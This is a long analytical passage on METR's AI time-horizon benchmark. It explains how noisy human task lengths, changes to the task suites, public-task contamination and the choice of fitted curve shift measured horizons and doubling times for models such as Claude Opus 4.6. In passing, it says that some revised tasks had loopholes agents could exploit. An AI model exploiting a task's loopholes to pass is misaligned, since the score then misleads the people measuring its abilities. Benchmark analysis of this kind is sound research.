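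log(recorded length) = log(true length) + error

where the error follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, in natural logarithms. About 80% of recorded lengths then lie within a factor of e^(1.28σ) of the true one.

METR calculated a σ of 0.78 for one baseline by comparing the times of different people who had succeeded at the same task. It calculated a σ of 1.05 for an estimate from tasks that had an estimate first and successful baselines later, treating the baselines as the truth. Averaging the logarithms of n baseline times divides σ by √n.

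| Source of the task length | σ | 80% of lengths are within a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| One successful baseline | 0.78 | 2.7 |
| Two successful baselines | 0.55 | 2.0 |
| Four successful baselines | 0.39 | 1.6 |
| Estimate | 1.05 | 3.8 |

METR rounds the first and last factors to three and four. An estimate of 16 hours would thus have an 80% range of roughly 4 to 61 hours. The error of an estimate has about twice the variance of the error of one successful baseline.

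The calibration can use only tasks that somebody completed. It therefore leaves out many of the longest tasks, which have estimates because nobody completed them and for which calibration matters most. Researchers may estimate the time for a 20-hour task less accurately than for a two-hour one, or they may overestimate most long tasks or underestimate most of them. Baselines are also noisy, so treating them as exact can make the estimates look less accurate than they are.

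### Why the longest recorded lengths tend to be too long

Even if overestimates and underestimates are equally common overall, overestimates are more common among the tasks with the longest recorded lengths. For example, suppose an invented suite has sixteen 4-hour tasks, eight 8-hour tasks and four 16-hour tasks. Half of the estimates are right, a quarter are twice the true length and a quarter are half of it.

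| Recorded length | Tasks | True lengths | Geometric mean of true lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 hours | 1 | One of 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 16 hours | 4 | Two of 16 hours, two of 8 | 11.3 hours |
| 8 hours | 9 | One of 16 hours, four of 8, four of 4 | 6.3 hours |

The length of the only task recorded as 32 hours is an overestimate, since the suite contains nothing that long. Tasks recorded as 8 or 16 hours are also overestimated on average, because shorter tasks are more numerous and more of them are mistakenly recorded at these lengths than longer ones are. The overestimate grows from a factor of 1.3 at 8 hours to 2 at 32 hours. Adding more tasks of the same kind would not remove the bias, because the proportions would stay the same.

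An agent's success depends on the work a task requires, whatever length is recorded for it. If tasks that take humans 16 hours are mistakenly recorded as 32 hours, an agent that passes half of all 16-hour tasks will still pass about half of these, and the fit will overestimate its time horizon. The mistake hardly affects a weaker agent's horizon, because that agent fails these tasks with either recorded length.

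The noise also makes the success curves shallower, because success depends less closely on recorded length than on true length. If an agent has many tasks on both sides of its horizon, the curve turns roughly around its 50% point and the horizon stays the same. The suite has few tasks beyond Opus 4.6's horizon and none longer than 30 hours. Opus 4.6 passes most of the tasks that determine its curve, so the curve turns around a point above 50% success, and flattening it moves the 50% point towards longer tasks.

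This would also explain why METR expects the same noise to make 80% horizons too short. If the curve pivots around a point between 50% and 80% success, flattening it lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon.

### Estimating a horizon without the noise

Nobody can remove unknown errors from the task lengths, but an analyst can add more errors of the same kind and see what happens. METR did this with simulation-extrapolation, a general statistical method for correcting results based on noisy measurements. The method has four steps:

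1. **Add noise.** Multiply each task length by a random factor. A number λ sets the variance of the added noise relative to the noise already present, which is 0.78²/n for a task with n successful baselines and 1.05² for an estimated one. METR left the SWAA tasks unchanged because they barely affect the result.
2. **Refit.** Fit the agent's success curve to the altered data. METR created 200 altered data sets for each value of λ.
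3. **Model the change.** Find the k that best fits the rule: horizon with added noise = observed horizon × e^(kλ).
4. **Project back.** Set λ to −1, which gives observed horizon × e^(−k).

The last step uses λ = −1 because the original data already contain one unit of noise. Adding λ units makes the total 1 + λ, which is zero when λ is −1.

For Opus 4.6, the standard estimate fell 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes, which corresponds to a k of about 0.45. By the same rule, doubling the noise variance would raise the horizon to almost 19 hours.

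Results varied widely among simulations with the same noise level. When the added noise was about equal to the noise already in the data, 95% of results fell between no change and a 150% increase. METR considers a reduction of zero to 60% plausible for frontier models, which would put Opus 4.6's horizon between about 4.8 and 12 hours. Almost all of this range lies within the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

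The projection also depends on the rule chosen in the third step, because curves that agree at the positive values of λ used in the simulations can disagree at −1. A straight line from 12 hours at λ = 0 to 19 hours at λ = 1 would reach about 5 hours at λ = −1, instead of 7 hours 38 minutes. No data exist at negative values of λ to show which estimate is more accurate.

The correction was much smaller when METR made all agents share one steepness. The horizon of Opus 4.6 was lower before correction, at about 8 hours 20 minutes, and fell only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes. This supports the idea that noise inflates the horizon mainly by flattening the agent's own curve, since one agent's results can't change a shared steepness much. Across the four parametric curves METR tried, the horizons ranged from about 8 hours 20 minutes to 12 hours before correction, and from 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours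 51 minutes after it.

That agreement makes a horizon of seven or eight hours more credible than a single extrapolation would, but the versions don't confirm it independently, because they all used the same tasks and the same assumptions about the noise.

For models before Opus 4.5, the noise had no substantial effect on 50% horizons but made 80% horizons too short. METR's rough overall correction for 80% horizons is an increase of 20%, with anything from zero to 50% plausible.

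### Capping every task at eight hours

METR also capped every task length at eight hours, a test that needs no extrapolation. The cap lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. Some horizons still exceeded eight hours, which METR takes as a sign that extreme overestimates of the longest tasks' lengths are not responsible for the high horizons.

The test rules out the possibility that a few tasks wrongly recorded as 20 or 30 hours produced the result. But with no task longer than eight hours, a horizon above eight hours means only that the fitted curve is still above 50% at the longest length in the data. If many of the tasks recorded as eight hours really take people four, an agent with a true horizon of five hours could have a measured horizon above eight.

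Simulation-extrapolation gives a larger reduction than the cap, as expected, because the cap does not affect errors below eight hours. The true reduction could lie between the two estimates.

### The effect on recent growth

Since noise raises the latest horizons and leaves earlier ones nearly unchanged, it makes recent growth look too fast. The measured doubling time is too short. If r is the corrected final horizon divided by the measured one, then

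correct doubling time = period / (measured doublings + log₂ r)

Here r is below 1, so log₂ r is negative and the correction removes doublings. A 36% reduction removes 0.65 of a doubling, and a 60% reduction removes 1.32 doublings. The table applies three possible reductions to a measured doubling time of 131 days, assuming the first model's horizon is correct.

| Reduction in the last model's horizon | Over 1 year | Over 2 years | Over 3 years |
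|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (eight-hour cap) | 141 days | 136 days | 134 days |
| 36% (simulation-extrapolation) | 171 days | 148 days | 142 days |
| 60% (largest plausible reduction) | 249 days | 172 days | 156 days |

These figures compare only the first and last models, and the doubling time from a line fitted to all the models would change less. METR estimated its doubling time of 131 days from models up to Opus 4.5. If only the last of eleven evenly spaced models needed the 36% correction, that estimate would rise to about 136 days. Random noise in the task lengths therefore explains little of the acceleration that METR reported in January.

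The correction matters much more for the growth rate between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the measured horizon rose from about five hours to about 12, which implies a doubling time of two months. If the correct horizon for Opus 4.6 is 7 hours 38 minutes and Opus 4.5 needs no correction, the doubling time is about four months. If both need the same percentage correction, it is still two months. Comparing two successive models with horizons near the length of the suite's longest tasks therefore can't show whether growth suddenly accelerated or continued the earlier trend.

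None of these calculations accounts for systematic error in the estimates, which was Tom Cunningham's concern. Simulation-extrapolation assumes that the errors average to zero on a logarithmic scale. If researchers underestimated the time needed for most of the tasks that nobody could finish, the correct horizons would be longer and recent growth faster, and this error could partly cancel the effect of random errors.

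More baselines would reduce both kinds of error, but they take a lot of human time. METR's fitted human curve implies that about a quarter of attempts at a 12-hour task succeed. If the 26 long tasks without measured times average 12 hours, and unsuccessful people work as long as successful ones, two successes on each task would take about 2,500 hours, as much human time as METR collected for the whole original paper. These baselines would reduce the typical error on those tasks from a factor of 3.8 to a factor of 2.

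### TH2 and tasks beyond a working day

By May 2026, the leading models had reached the limit of TH1.1. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's update, TH2, on 20 November. The update adds tasks that are more open-ended and tasks with far longer estimated human times than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. The doubling time on TH2 is 3.6 months (about 110 days). On TH1.1, it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

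Adding longer tasks corrects part of the bias at the top of TH1.1. A model with a 12-hour horizon is near the top of a suite that ends at 30 hours, but it would not be near the top of a suite with many tasks lasting several days or weeks. Its failures on those longer tasks would constrain its success curve, so noise in the task lengths would inflate its horizon less. The bias would still affect models near the top of the new suite.

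Errors in individual task lengths could be larger than before. If an estimate of one working month were as accurate as METR's estimates for TH1.1, its 80% range would run from about one working week to nearly four months. Measuring such tasks directly is hardly practical, because three attempts at each of ten month-long tasks would take about 5,000 hours, twice the total for the original paper, and many attempts would probably fail.

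A moderate error shared by the longest tasks could account for the difference between doubling times of 131 and 110 days. If horizons really doubled every 131 days, a measured doubling time of 110 days would require the last model's horizon to be overestimated by a factor of about 1.5 over one year, or about 3 over three years. Errors of that size are common in estimates for single tasks, but they would shift a model's horizon that far only if they were in the same direction for most tasks with lengths near that horizon.

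Open-ended tasks are also hard to assign a length, because the time a person needs depends on how good the result has to be. In one of METR's new tests, models designed evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the evaluations and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. A person might produce a weak evaluation in a day but need weeks for a useful one, so the task has no definite length until someone decides what quality is required. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results show weaknesses in judgment that a time horizon for automatically scored software tasks would miss, but they can't be used to determine what length to assign the tasks.

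The human time for a project lasting weeks also depends on how many people do it. Cotra points out that several engineers can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, but they can often build different parts of a month-long software project at once. METR excludes tasks that split trivially into independent pieces, such as a thousand separate one-hour problems, but most large projects can be only partly divided. A colleague of Cotra's at METR therefore proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need.

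That change would affect the growth rate, because teams save a larger share of the time on longer tasks. Suppose a team takes one hour on a task that takes one person an hour, but 40 hours on a project that would take one person 160. If an agent's horizon grows from the first task to the second, it doubles 7.3 times when measured in one person's time and 5.3 times in team time. A doubling time of 3.6 months in one person's time would then be about five months in team time, even if every human time were measured perfectly.

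## How the choice of tasks changes levels and growth

Changing which tasks are in METR's suite can change the measured growth rate, even if the human times stay the same. Tasks of the same length vary widely in how hard they are for agents. The suite has only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to 30 hours, so a few unusual ones can have a large influence at any given length. In its March 2026 note, METR called the task distribution the most important source of uncertainty in its time horizons, often contributing a factor of two in either direction.

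### From TH1 to TH1.1

METR provided the best evidence in January 2026, when it replaced its TH1 task suite with TH1.1 and measured 14 models again. It added 73 HCAST tasks that had passed its quality checks since the original paper, removed 15 tasks and revised 53 others. Of the revised tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new human time and 13 got both. The revised and removed tasks generally had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that agents could exploit. Only 102 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 are unchanged from TH1.

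| Models included | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with TH1 horizons for the three earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The horizons of individual models show where the faster growth came from. The last column gives each change in doublings.

| Model | Release | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change | Doublings |
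|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | March 2023 | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% | −0.6 |
| GPT-4 1106 | November 2023 | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% | −1.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 60 min | +7% | +0.1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 min | 101 min | +18% | +0.2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% | +0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% | +0.1 |

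(METR's TH1 figure for o3 was 110 minutes in the original paper.)

From TH1 to TH1.1, the horizons of early models fell and those of recent models rose, which steepened the trend line. GPT-5 was released 877 days after GPT-4 0314. Over that period, the horizon doubled 4.7 times on TH1, or once every 187 days, and 5.9 times on TH1.1, or once every 148 days.

About three quarters of the increase in the gap between the older and recent models comes from lower horizons for the two GPT-4 models, which were released in 2023. Their horizons fell by an average of 0.9 doublings, while those of the five recent models rose by an average of 0.3.

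The doubling time since 2019 hardly moved because METR kept the TH1 horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. About 13 doublings separate GPT-2 from Claude Opus 4.5, and the new suite adds only 0.1 doublings to that. Keeping the old values is probably harmless for GPT-2 and GPT-3, which score zero on everything outside SWAA. It is less safe for GPT-3.5, which passed 95% of SWAA tasks and 1% of HCAST tasks, according to Kwa and colleagues. Its horizon therefore falls in the gap between the two sets, where a few new tasks could move it.

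METR's update mostly remeasured existing models, which had not improved in the meantime. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, nevertheless treated it as news about AI progress. The post put growth at about tenfold per year, compared with threefold before 2024, and considered this suggestive of short timelines to artificial general intelligence. Tenfold growth per year is a doubling every 110 days, but TH1 had already given 109 days for models since 2024. The evidence for acceleration doesn't depend on the new tasks either, because on both suites the doubling time since 2024 is about a third shorter than the one since 2023. The 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues measured on TH2 should also be read cautiously as evidence about AI progress, because TH2 changed the mix of tasks again.

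METR points out that the new doubling time since 2023, 131 days, lies within the confidence interval for the old one, 165 days. This is less reassuring than it sounds because the interval describes how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks. A rough calculation that gives every task equal influence suggests the change is two to three times the typical effect of replacing and adding that many tasks at random. This fits METR's explanation that the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

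### Harder tasks and shorter human times look alike

Let d(t) be the average extra difficulty, for agents, of a suite's tasks of length t, measured in doublings of human time. A task with a d of 1 is as hard as a typical task twice as long. If a is an agent's ability on the same scale, its horizon h satisfies

log₂ h = a − d(h)

If METR replaces tasks of a few minutes with equally long tasks that are as hard for models as tasks 1.4 times longer, the measured horizons of models with horizons of a few minutes fall by a factor of about 1.4. If it also adds tasks of several hours that are easier than existing tasks of the same length, the measured horizons of recent models rise. Together, these changes make growth look faster, even though every human time is correct.

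A wrong human time has the same effect. If METR records a one-hour task as 30 minutes, the task is one doubling harder for agents than its recorded length suggests. The agents' results alone therefore can't show whether TH1.1 contains harder short tasks or short tasks whose human times are too low.

METR changed the tasks and 26 of the human times together, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of baselining. An analyst could measure part of that effect by refitting the TH1 horizons, changing only the human times of the 13 tasks that received a new time and no other change, because the old agent results on those tasks are still valid. ErnestScribbler varied only the treatment of human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, compared with 21% between the two suites for models since 2023.

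METR also switched from Vivaria, its own software for running agents, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It tested some models with each combination of tasks and software.

| Tasks | Software | GPT-4o | o3 | Doublings between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH1 | Vivaria | 9.2 min | 94 min | 3.4 |
| TH1 | Inspect | 6.0 min | 78 min | 3.7 |
| TH1.1 | Vivaria | 6 min | 116 min | 4.3 |
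| TH1.1 | Inspect | 5 min | 119 min | 4.6 |

Changing the tasks widened the gap between the horizons of GPT-4o and o3 by about 0.9 doublings, and changing the software added about 0.3. METR describes the software's contribution as relatively small, which is fair for most horizons, but it accounts for about a quarter of this widening. That share is imprecise because METR rounded GPT-4o's horizon on the new suite to whole minutes. The software can't explain the 35% fall in GPT-4 0314's horizon, since METR ran that model on the new tasks with Vivaria, the old software.

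The GPT-4 declines may exaggerate how much the tasks changed. Both GPT-4 versions have horizons in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises with human time, so a small change in success rates changes the horizon a lot. GPT-4 1106's horizon was more than 50% longer than its predecessor's on TH1, but the two are practically equal on TH1.1.

### Leaving out the shortest tasks

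Kwa and colleagues began with only the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks and nine models from 2023 and 2024. Horizons doubled about every six months across all nine models, but about every three months across the 2024 models alone. The period was too short to extrapolate from reliably. Megan Kinniment, a co-author, later described a very early version of the plot, in which the models had been released within six months of one another. The 95% interval for the time horizon forecast 12 months ahead ran from 30 minutes to two years.

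METR built SWAA, a set of short tasks, to extend the trend back to 2019. Without SWAA and the models before 2023, the doubling time is 172 days instead of 207, a difference within the margin of error. Most of this difference probably comes from dropping the early years rather than the short tasks. METR found in March 2026 that removing SWAA changes the horizons by less than 10%, and TH1 with SWAA included gave a similar doubling time of 165 days for models since 2023.

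Errors in the SWAA tasks mainly affect the trend before 2023. For example, GPT-2 has a one-in-four chance of passing some multiple-choice SWAA tasks by guessing, which makes its measured horizon slightly too long and the measured long-run growth rate slightly too low.

### Messier tasks

METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. To test whether this affects the trend, Kwa and colleagues rated each HCAST and RE-Bench task for 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment, a limited resource, an irreversible mistake or unclear scoring. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

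On HCAST, each additional point of messiness lowered agents' success rates by about 8 percentage points, after accounting for task length. For an agent near 50% success with a steepness of 0.6, that has the same effect as making the task about 1.4 times as long. Adding one point of messiness to every task in a suite would therefore shorten the measured horizons by about a third.

Success rates on tasks under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025, whether the tasks were messier or tidier. This suggests that messiness mostly changes the level of performance rather than its growth, at least within the range METR tested. It is weak evidence about tasks as messy as a research project, and equal gains in success rates do not guarantee equal doubling times.

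Messiness could still affect growth if it varies with task length, and longer tasks in METR's suite tend to be messier. Suppose one-hour tasks score two points higher for messiness than one-minute tasks. Going from one-minute to one-hour tasks would then add as much difficulty as about 7 doublings of human time at constant messiness, although human time doubles only 5.9 times. A doubling time of 131 days on that suite would be about 110 days on a suite with constant messiness. If METR later added long tasks that were unusually tidy, growth would seem to speed up.

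A change that makes a task harder for people can make it easier for an agent. In one HCAST task, the agent has to find a fact in a folder of research papers. Kwa and colleagues gave the files meaningless names and removed the name of the relevant report from the instructions. People then took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact phrase "AR report", found nothing because the document was called "ARA report", and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more broadly. Replacing the original with the new version would lengthen o1's horizon, because the task would count as more than twice as long and o1 would pass it more often.

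### Public and private tasks

If the tasks or their solutions are online, models may have seen them in training. Newer models have had more chances to see them, which would make growth look too fast. In TH1.1, one of the 66 SWAA tasks, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks are public.

METR recalculated the horizons with only the private tasks. Most 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, in either direction, but that of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on four of the five tasks:

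| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Turn GPT-2 into a chatbot | 0% | 100% |
| Get GPT-3.5 to solve programming problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Predict the best settings for a larger training run | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a model with scrambled embeddings | 50% | 100% |

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. The model is also unusually good at other tasks that, like these, involve optimising a number. METR therefore suspects that the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter.

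The five RE-Bench tasks make up only 2% of the suite, but they determine whether the measured growth from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is rapid or moderate. If Opus 4.5's time horizon is still five hours on the private tasks, the increase to 7 hours 11 minutes for Opus 4.6 implies a doubling about every five months, compared with every two months on the full suite. Also correcting the private-task estimate for noise in human times lowers Opus 4.6's time horizon to 5 hours 20 minutes.

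### The HCAST contributor's reanalysis

An earlier test of private tasks seemed to contradict the whole trend. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* is by someone who wrote one of the tasks and distrusted some of the human times. Nobody completed that task in a baseline, so METR's main evidence for its length was the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. The contributor and the tester both earned more if the reported hours were higher. METR's data list the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

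The contributor first removed every task with an estimated length. To the contributor's surprise, this changed almost nothing, and the trend still reached month-long tasks before 2030. One likely reason is that agents failed most of these tasks in May 2025. If an agent is certain to fail a task, recording the task's length as 10 hours or 18 makes little difference to the agent's fitted curve.

Using only fully private HCAST tasks had a much larger effect, moving the projected date to mid-2039. Kinniment replied that the filter had also removed the easiest tasks. The contributor had left out SWAA, although it was also private. Without it, the models from before 2023 passed no tasks and dropped off the trend line.

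Thomas Kwa estimated how much this widens the error bars. Having only 32 of the 170 tasks left widens them by a factor of √(170/32), or 2.3. Shortening the period from six years to two widens the error bars on the slope by another factor of three, for a total of 6.9. The paper's margin of error on the doubling time was about 19%, so the new margin would be over 130%, and the data would be compatible with no growth. When Kwa ran a similar analysis, some of the resampled trends did slope downward.

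After adding SWAA back, Kwa found a doubling time of roughly eight months instead of seven, with large error bars. The contributor accepted the criticism, did the same, and changed the date from mid-2039 to mid-2030. One would expect this slightly slower growth if newer models had benefited from seeing public tasks, but the difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

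*How to game the METR plot* argues that the 14 original tasks of one to four hours carried too much weight in 2025. Most tasks around that length were cybersecurity competitions or machine-learning exercises, and METR had published their topics. A developer could improve its score by training on similar problems, perhaps unintentionally, since AI companies want their models to have these skills anyway.

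For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the one- to two-hour tasks, but its horizon was just 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours. The author counted only six tasks in that range, mostly cybersecurity competitions, and suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model on such skills for safety reasons.

Fourteen tasks over two doublings is seven per doubling. If they are evenly spread and we ignore METR's weighting of task families, passing one more task lengthens an agent's horizon by about 10%. Passing two more lengthens it by 22%, or over a month of progress at one doubling every 131 days.

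The post also suggested that success falls steadily with task length only because of SWAA. When a commenter reran the analysis without SWAA, average success fell by 7.6 percentage points per doubling of task length, close to the 7.2 points with SWAA included. Length explained 51% of the variation, down from 83%, but removing SWAA narrows the range of lengths, which would lower that figure even if the relationship were unchanged.

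Another commenter argued that the exponential trend rests on six years of data and on similar trends in other datasets, not on 14 tasks. That is a good defence of the long-run doubling time, but it does not answer another objection in the same discussion, that forecasters need the recent growth rate because the industry has changed so much. The recent rate depends on far fewer tasks. If developers focused increasingly on cybersecurity and machine learning during 2025, horizons would have grown faster on METR's suite than on other software work, and better human baselines would not correct the difference.

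## How the fitted curve changes levels and growth

The same tasks, human times and agent results can give different horizons depending on which curve an analyst fits to them. By early 2026 this choice had begun to matter for the strongest models, because their horizons were close to the length of the longest tasks in the TH1.1 suite, where few tasks constrain the curve.

### The penalty on steep curves

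The β² penalty that METR removed in March 2026 had made every success curve slightly too flat. As with noisy task lengths, a flatter curve moves a strong agent's 50% point towards longer tasks. A weak agent fails most tasks, so its 50% point moves towards shorter ones.

In his March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry found that the penalty tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, with less effect on models in between. The penalty therefore changed the slope of the trend as well as its level.

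Suppose the penalty reduces the steepness of two agents' curves from 0.7 to 0.6. The weak agent's curve pivots at the point where it succeeds 20% of the time, and the strong agent's at the point where it succeeds 80% of the time. The weak agent's horizon falls by 20% and the strong agent's rises by 26%, which widens the gap between them by 0.66 doublings. If the strong agent was released 800 days after the weak one and the true gap is four doublings, the measured doubling time is 172 days instead of 200.

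The real effect was probably smaller. METR's correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. In January 2026, before the correction, METR published a doubling time of 131 days. If the last model's horizon alone fell by 20%, that doubling time would become 136 days when measured over three years, or 148 days when measured over one year.

Kwa and colleagues tested the penalty in 2025 by varying its strength between 0.01 and 0.2, and reported that the trend was not sensitive to it. That conclusion was reasonable at the time because their best model, o3, had a horizon under two hours in a suite that extended to 30 hours, so the suite had plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. The same check can produce a different result once a model's horizon approaches the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

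### Failures on very easy tasks

Removing the penalty did not remove every source of flattening. A logistic curve predicts almost no failures on easy tasks, so the few that occur strongly affect the fit. With a 12-hour horizon and a steepness of 0.7, an agent should fail a one-minute task about once in 750 attempts. Logistic regression scores each outcome by the logarithm of its predicted probability, so one such failure lowers the curve's score about as much as ten failures on 12-hour tasks.

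In Barry's example, an agent succeeds on 90% of tasks where the curve predicts 99.9%. By the logarithmic score, that prediction is no better than giving each task a 50% chance. Fitting the curve to such results makes it flatter, which allows for more failures on easy tasks but also predicts more successes on very long ones, where TH1.1 has few results to contradict it.

To measure the distortion, Barry counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its results. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. These figures imply that the fitted curve's steepness rose from about 0.4 to about 0.65.

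The change substantially lowered the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6, the model whose horizon is closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks. It would therefore reduce measured growth. If the horizon rose from five hours for Opus 4.5 to nine hours for Opus 4.6 in two and a half months, it doubled about every three months, compared with every two months if it rose to 12 hours.

An occasional failure on a one-minute task is weak evidence of whether an agent can complete half of all 10-hour tasks, though it matters to anyone who needs a reliable agent.

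### Alternative success curves

Barry tried several ways to make the fit less sensitive to easy tasks. The table shows the results for Opus 4.6 with four curves. All values except the 12-hour figure are approximate, because they come from reversing METR's rounded corrections for noise in task lengths.

| Curve | How it works | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | Each agent has its own steepness | 12 hours | 70 minutes |
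| Reliability ceiling | Multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995 | 11 hours 10 minutes | 77 minutes |
| Weibull | Treats failure like death in a survival study | 11 hours 10 minutes | 68 minutes |
| Shared steepness | All agents have the same steepness | 8 hours 20 minutes | 96 minutes |

The reliability ceiling keeps the predicted failure rate at or above one in 200 attempts, however easy the task. Barry based this loosely on research suggesting that people fail between one in 200 and one in 100 trivial tasks. A variant of this curve also assumes that attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Barry chose a correlation of 0.1, which makes eight attempts at one task about as informative as five independent ones.

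The Cauchy curve predicts a higher failure rate on easy tasks than the logistic curve does. If both curves predict 80% success on tasks two doublings shorter than the horizon, then on tasks ten doublings shorter the logistic curve predicts 99.9% and the Cauchy curve 95%. Barry also fitted both curves by minimising squared errors, which limits how much any single surprising failure can affect the fit.

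Other methods assume no particular formula. The simplest averages the success rates on all tasks within a factor of two of a given length. A local regression fits a separate line around each length, using the nearest half of the data. Neither method forces success to decline as tasks get longer, so Barry also tried two flexible curves that do.

Across these methods, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. Most alternatives gave a lower 50% horizon than the standard curve. Other models' horizons generally changed less, so replacing the standard curve would usually lower the estimate of recent growth. The results stayed within METR's published confidence intervals, but those intervals are very wide.

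### Testing the curves on unseen task families

Barry compared the curves by how well each predicted results left out of the fit, using squared error and the logarithmic score. For each agent and task family, Barry removed the agent's attempts at that family, refitted the curve and predicted the missing results. Leaving out single tasks would have made the test too easy, because tasks in a family are so similar.

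The logistic curve with shared steepness did best on both scores. Barry started from the idea that a penalty, if useful at all, should pull each agent's steepness towards the average rather than towards zero. Predictions kept improving as this pull got stronger, and at its limit all agents have the same steepness. Estimating a separate steepness for each agent apparently adds more noise than information.

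Nguyen and Fithian confirmed the result with a different split of the same data. They divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Curves with shared steepness were more accurate than METR's standard curve on 11 of 12 accuracy measures, and their shared spline did better still.

This is a good reason to prefer 8 hours 20 minutes to 12 hours as the time horizon for Opus 4.6. It is weaker evidence about the longest tasks, because the test averages over the whole suite, and a curve can predict most tasks well while still being wrong about those.

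If the last model's horizon fell by the same 30% and the first model's did not change, a doubling time of 131 days measured over three years would become 140 days.

### Does the trend depend on the 50% threshold?

In the original paper, the 80% horizons were much shorter than the 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days compared with 207. This seems to show that the growth rate doesn't depend on the chosen success rate. With METR's curve, however, the two horizons are related by

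log₂(80% horizon) = log₂(50% horizon) − 1.39/β

where β is the steepness with base-2 logarithms. The two trends can differ only if β changes with release date. Their agreement shows that agents' curves became neither much steeper nor much flatter between 2019 and 2025. It does not provide a second measurement of growth, and with shared steepness the two doubling times would be identical by construction.

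Thomas Kwa also noted in the January note for METR that an agent can lower its 80% horizon by improving on tasks it passes only 20% of the time. The logistic curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately, so new successes on long tasks flatten the curve, and the flatter curve predicts more failures on short tasks. Kwa described the 80% horizon as something of an afterthought, added as a robustness check.

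On its results page, METR says it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends are so similar. That similarity is weak evidence if one fitted curve largely determines both trends. Kwa estimates that testing this at 99% would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. Far fewer than 1% of those tasks could be faulty, because if 2% were, no model could exceed 98% and every model's 99% horizon would appear to be zero.

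### Giving partial credit

METR's rule for converting graded scores into passes and failures can also affect the trend. Suppose the pass mark is 0.8 and an agent scores 0.6 on every attempt. Its success rate is 0% under METR's rule but 60% if the analyst uses the scores directly.

When Kwa and colleagues tried the second approach, continuous scoring, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose from about one hour to nearly two. They thought this method made better use of the eight-hour RE-Bench tasks, where early agents made some progress but rarely matched people. But they also thought it overstated the horizons of recent agents, because averaging a score of 50% is usually easier than matching human performance half the time.

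Continuous scoring raises the growth rate too, because longer tasks are more likely to have graded scores. All the SWAA tasks are pass or fail, so GPT-2's horizon stays at two seconds. Doubling Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon shortens the doubling time between GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from about 204 days to 187. GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were released less than two years apart, and the doubling time between them would fall from about 210 days to 160 if GPT-4's horizon did not change.

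With either scoring method, o3's horizon was above the long-run trend, which Kwa and colleagues took as a possible sign of faster growth in 2024 and early 2025.

### Estimating abilities and the trend together

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* replaces METR's two separate fits with one Bayesian model, which estimates every unknown together and gives a range of plausible values for each. The chance that agent j succeeds at task i is

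p = σ(aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ))

- θⱼ is the agent's ability, which follows a trend over release dates.
- bᵢ is the task's difficulty, which rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time but also has a random part.
- aᵢ measures how sharply the task separates strong agents from weak ones.

METR's curve has a separate slope for each agent, and it predicts the same success rate for a given agent on all tasks of the same length. The model here instead has a separate slope for each task and allows two one-hour tasks to differ in difficulty.

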